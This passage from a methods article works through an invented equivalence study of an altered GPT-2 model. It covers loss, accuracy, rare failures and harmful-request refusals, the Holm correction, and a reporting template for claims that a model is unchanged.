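For positive controls, the study used two methods that skip some of the model's layers. Earlier measurements predicted losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points, and the study measured 1.07 and 1.67. The test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but both were larger than predicted. The study fixed an equivalence bound of 0.3 points beforehand. Storing the weights in 4 bits counted as equivalent (+0.01, interval −0.10 to 0.12), while a 3-bit method lost 0.70 points.

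In the invented study, the folded copy matches the original apart from rounding. The positive control for loss is 0.040 nats worse than the original, with a 90% interval of 0.034 to 0.046, entirely beyond the margin. The other tests also detect the damage in their damaged copies, so the team can go on to test the altered model.

### The four results

**Loss.** This result comes from the earlier example with 2,000 documents. The loss rises by 0.012 nats, with a 90% interval of 0.006 to 0.018, and the altered model passes.

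**Accuracy.** Of the 4,000 questions, 212 change from right to wrong and 188 from wrong to right. The churn is 10 per cent and the net change is −24 questions, or −0.6 points. The standard error is

√[(0.10 − 0.006²)/4,000] = 0.0050

or 0.50 points. The 90% interval is −0.6 ± 1.645 × 0.50, which runs from −1.4 to +0.2 points. This is within the margin of 2, so the altered model passes. Anyone who relies on particular answers should still look at the 400 that changed.

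**Rare failures.** The loss rises by more than 1 nat on 2 of the 10,000 documents. The upper bound is the rate at which so few failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time. If the expected number of failures is λ, the chance of seeing at most two is

e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2)

This equals 0.05 when λ is 6.30, so the bound is 6.30/10,000, or 0.063 per cent. That is below the limit of 0.1 per cent.

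The protocol's second condition bans any rise in loss above 10 nats, because a count of failures does not measure how bad they are. GPT-2 XL without layer normalization failed catastrophically on 3 of 10,000 sequences. Three failures give an upper bound of 0.078 per cent, so the model would have met the first condition if no other sequence's loss rose by more than 1 nat. It would still have failed the second. In the invented study, the larger of the two rises is 1.9 nats, so the altered model passes.

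**Refusals.** The original refuses 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the altered model 955. It complies with 25 requests that the original refused, and refuses 10 that the original complied with. The net change is −1.5 points, and the standard error is

√[(0.035 − 0.015²)/1,000] = 0.0059

or 0.59 points. The lower bound is −1.5 − 1.645 × 0.59, or about −2.5 points, so the altered model fails. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to −0.3, which means that refusals have almost certainly fallen, though perhaps by less than the margin. In the sample, the number of harmful requests that succeed has risen by half, from 30 to 45.

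The fine-tuned control refuses 957 requests, which suggests that the extra training caused most of the drop in refusals. Knowing this helps the team plan a repair, but people who use the altered model will get fewer refusals whatever the cause.

A smaller test could easily have missed the change. Jerry Kaplan tested the model on 35 harmful requests, and it refused 87 per cent of them before fine-tuning on correct medical advice and 79 per cent afterwards. That 8-point drop could have been noise, because a test of this size could reliably detect only drops of at least about 11 to 23 points.

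The team uses a language model to judge whether each reply is a refusal, and the judge's errors also matter because only 35 verdicts differ. If it were wrong once in 100 replies, it would make about 20 mistakes on the 2,000 replies from the two models. Two reviewers therefore read every pair of replies with differing verdicts, and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model wrote which reply.

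### One failure out of four

The protocol requires a pass on all four endpoints, so the team can't claim that the altered model behaves the same as the original. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) applies the same rule to some drugs. A migraine treatment, for instance, may have to relieve both the headache and whichever other symptom bothers the patient most. Each test stays at its 5 per cent level, as do the two halves of TOST.

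The rule makes success harder, but the FDA rejects the suggestion that companies should compensate with a looser significance level, and recommends larger studies.

Suppose the alteration has really raised the loss by 0.010 nats, lowered accuracy and refusals by half a point each, and caused severe failures on 2 documents in 10,000. All four changes are well inside the limits. The chance of passing is 91 per cent each for loss and accuracy, 95 per cent for rare failures and 81 per cent for refusals. If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is 64 per cent, compared with 94 per cent if the alteration had changed nothing. A team that wants at least an 80 per cent chance of passing all four, however the tests are correlated, should plan for a 95 per cent chance of passing each one.

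The team still wants to report the three endpoints that passed. Listing them would mean making separate claims chosen after the results were known, and with four endpoints the risk of at least one false claim could reach 20 per cent. The protocol therefore specifies the Holm procedure as a fallback. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next smallest with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable as the one observed if the true difference were exactly at the limit.

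| Endpoint | Result | Interval or bound | p | Threshold | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.6 points | −1.4 to +0.2 | 0.0026 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Rare failures | 2 in 10,000 | At most 0.063% | 0.0028 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Loss | +0.012 nats | 0.006 to 0.018 | 0.0085 | 0.025 | Yes |
| Refusals | −1.5 points | At least −2.5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No |

Another method in the FDA's guidance tests the endpoints in a fixed order, each at the 5 per cent level, and stops at the first failure. The same three claims would pass if refusals were tested last, but none would pass if refusals were tested first, as their importance might suggest.

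The team can now publish a narrower claim:

On English web text, the altered model's average loss is within 0.02 nats of the original's. Its accuracy on general-knowledge questions is within 2 points of the original's, although 10 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On mixed text, its loss rises by more than 1 nat on fewer than 0.1 per cent of documents. The study did not show that the altered model refuses harmful requests as reliably as the original. Refusals fell from 97.0 to 95.5 per cent, and the true fall could be as large as 2.5 points.

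To support a stronger claim, the team could retrain the model to restore its refusals and test the result on new requests. A larger study of the present model is less attractive because, if the true fall is 1.5 points, it would need about 8,600 requests for an 80 per cent chance of passing.

### "No significant change in loss"

As in the earlier example, a team without a protocol could have written this sentence after scoring 200 of the documents, but not after scoring all 2,000. "No significant change in accuracy" would be true even after scoring all 4,000 questions (p = 0.23).

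Both sentences omit how large a change is consistent with the data and the fact that one answer in ten switched between right and wrong. A team that tested only loss and accuracy would have missed the refusals.

### A reporting template

Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence for a compressed model should state a margin, give the result of a paired test, report churn beside the net change, compare the sample size with the number required, and come with item-by-item results. An altered model needs a few more entries:

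1. The exact claim, with the languages, kinds of text and uses it covers.
2. A hash of each model's weights, and the training of the altered model and the control.
3. Each endpoint's margin, the reason for it, and the date the team fixed it.
4. The unit of analysis, the number of units required and tested, and the number of training runs, including failed ones.
5. The net change with its 90% interval, and the churn or the number of severe failures.
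6. The results of the null tests and positive controls.
7. The verdict on the whole claim, and the rule that allows any narrower one.
8. The outputs for every item.

The fourth entry is easy to neglect because a benchmark score alone doesn't show which sources of variation its error bar includes. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an explicit statistical model makes benchmark results more reliable.

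### The cost, and a lighter version

Repeated training accounts for most of the computing cost. Baroni and colleagues used 26 GPU-hours to fine-tune GPT-2 XL without layer normalization and 14 to fine-tune the control. Five runs of each would take 200 GPU-hours, or about $600 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. The same ten runs for GPT-2 Small would take 12.5 GPU-hours. A claim about one released model needs only one run of each.

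Testing takes little compute compared with fine-tuning. With documents of about 1,000 tokens, the loss and rare-failure tests process about 12 million tokens per model, while one fine-tuning run of GPT-2 Small used about 150 million. The larger burden is probably the time people need to justify margins, collect requests and read disputed replies.

Researchers who are still trying out alterations can do much less, provided that they don't claim equivalence. One altered model, one control and a second run of the original are enough to start with. With 500 documents and the same spread as before, the 90% interval for loss would extend about 0.011 nats on either side of the estimate. With 1,000 questions and 10% churn, the interval for accuracy would extend 1.6 points on either side. If the loss rose by 0.012 nats, they could report that the data rule out a rise of more than 0.023 nats.

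*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends calculating a test's power before running it. For example, with 100 harmful requests and a churn of 3.5 per cent, the interval for refusals would extend about 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the test could detect a collapse in refusals but not the decline in the invented study.

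Software can handle much of the analysis. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of related items and applies the Holm procedure. But its power function calculates the number of items needed to detect a difference, so researchers planning an equivalence test still need the TOST formula.
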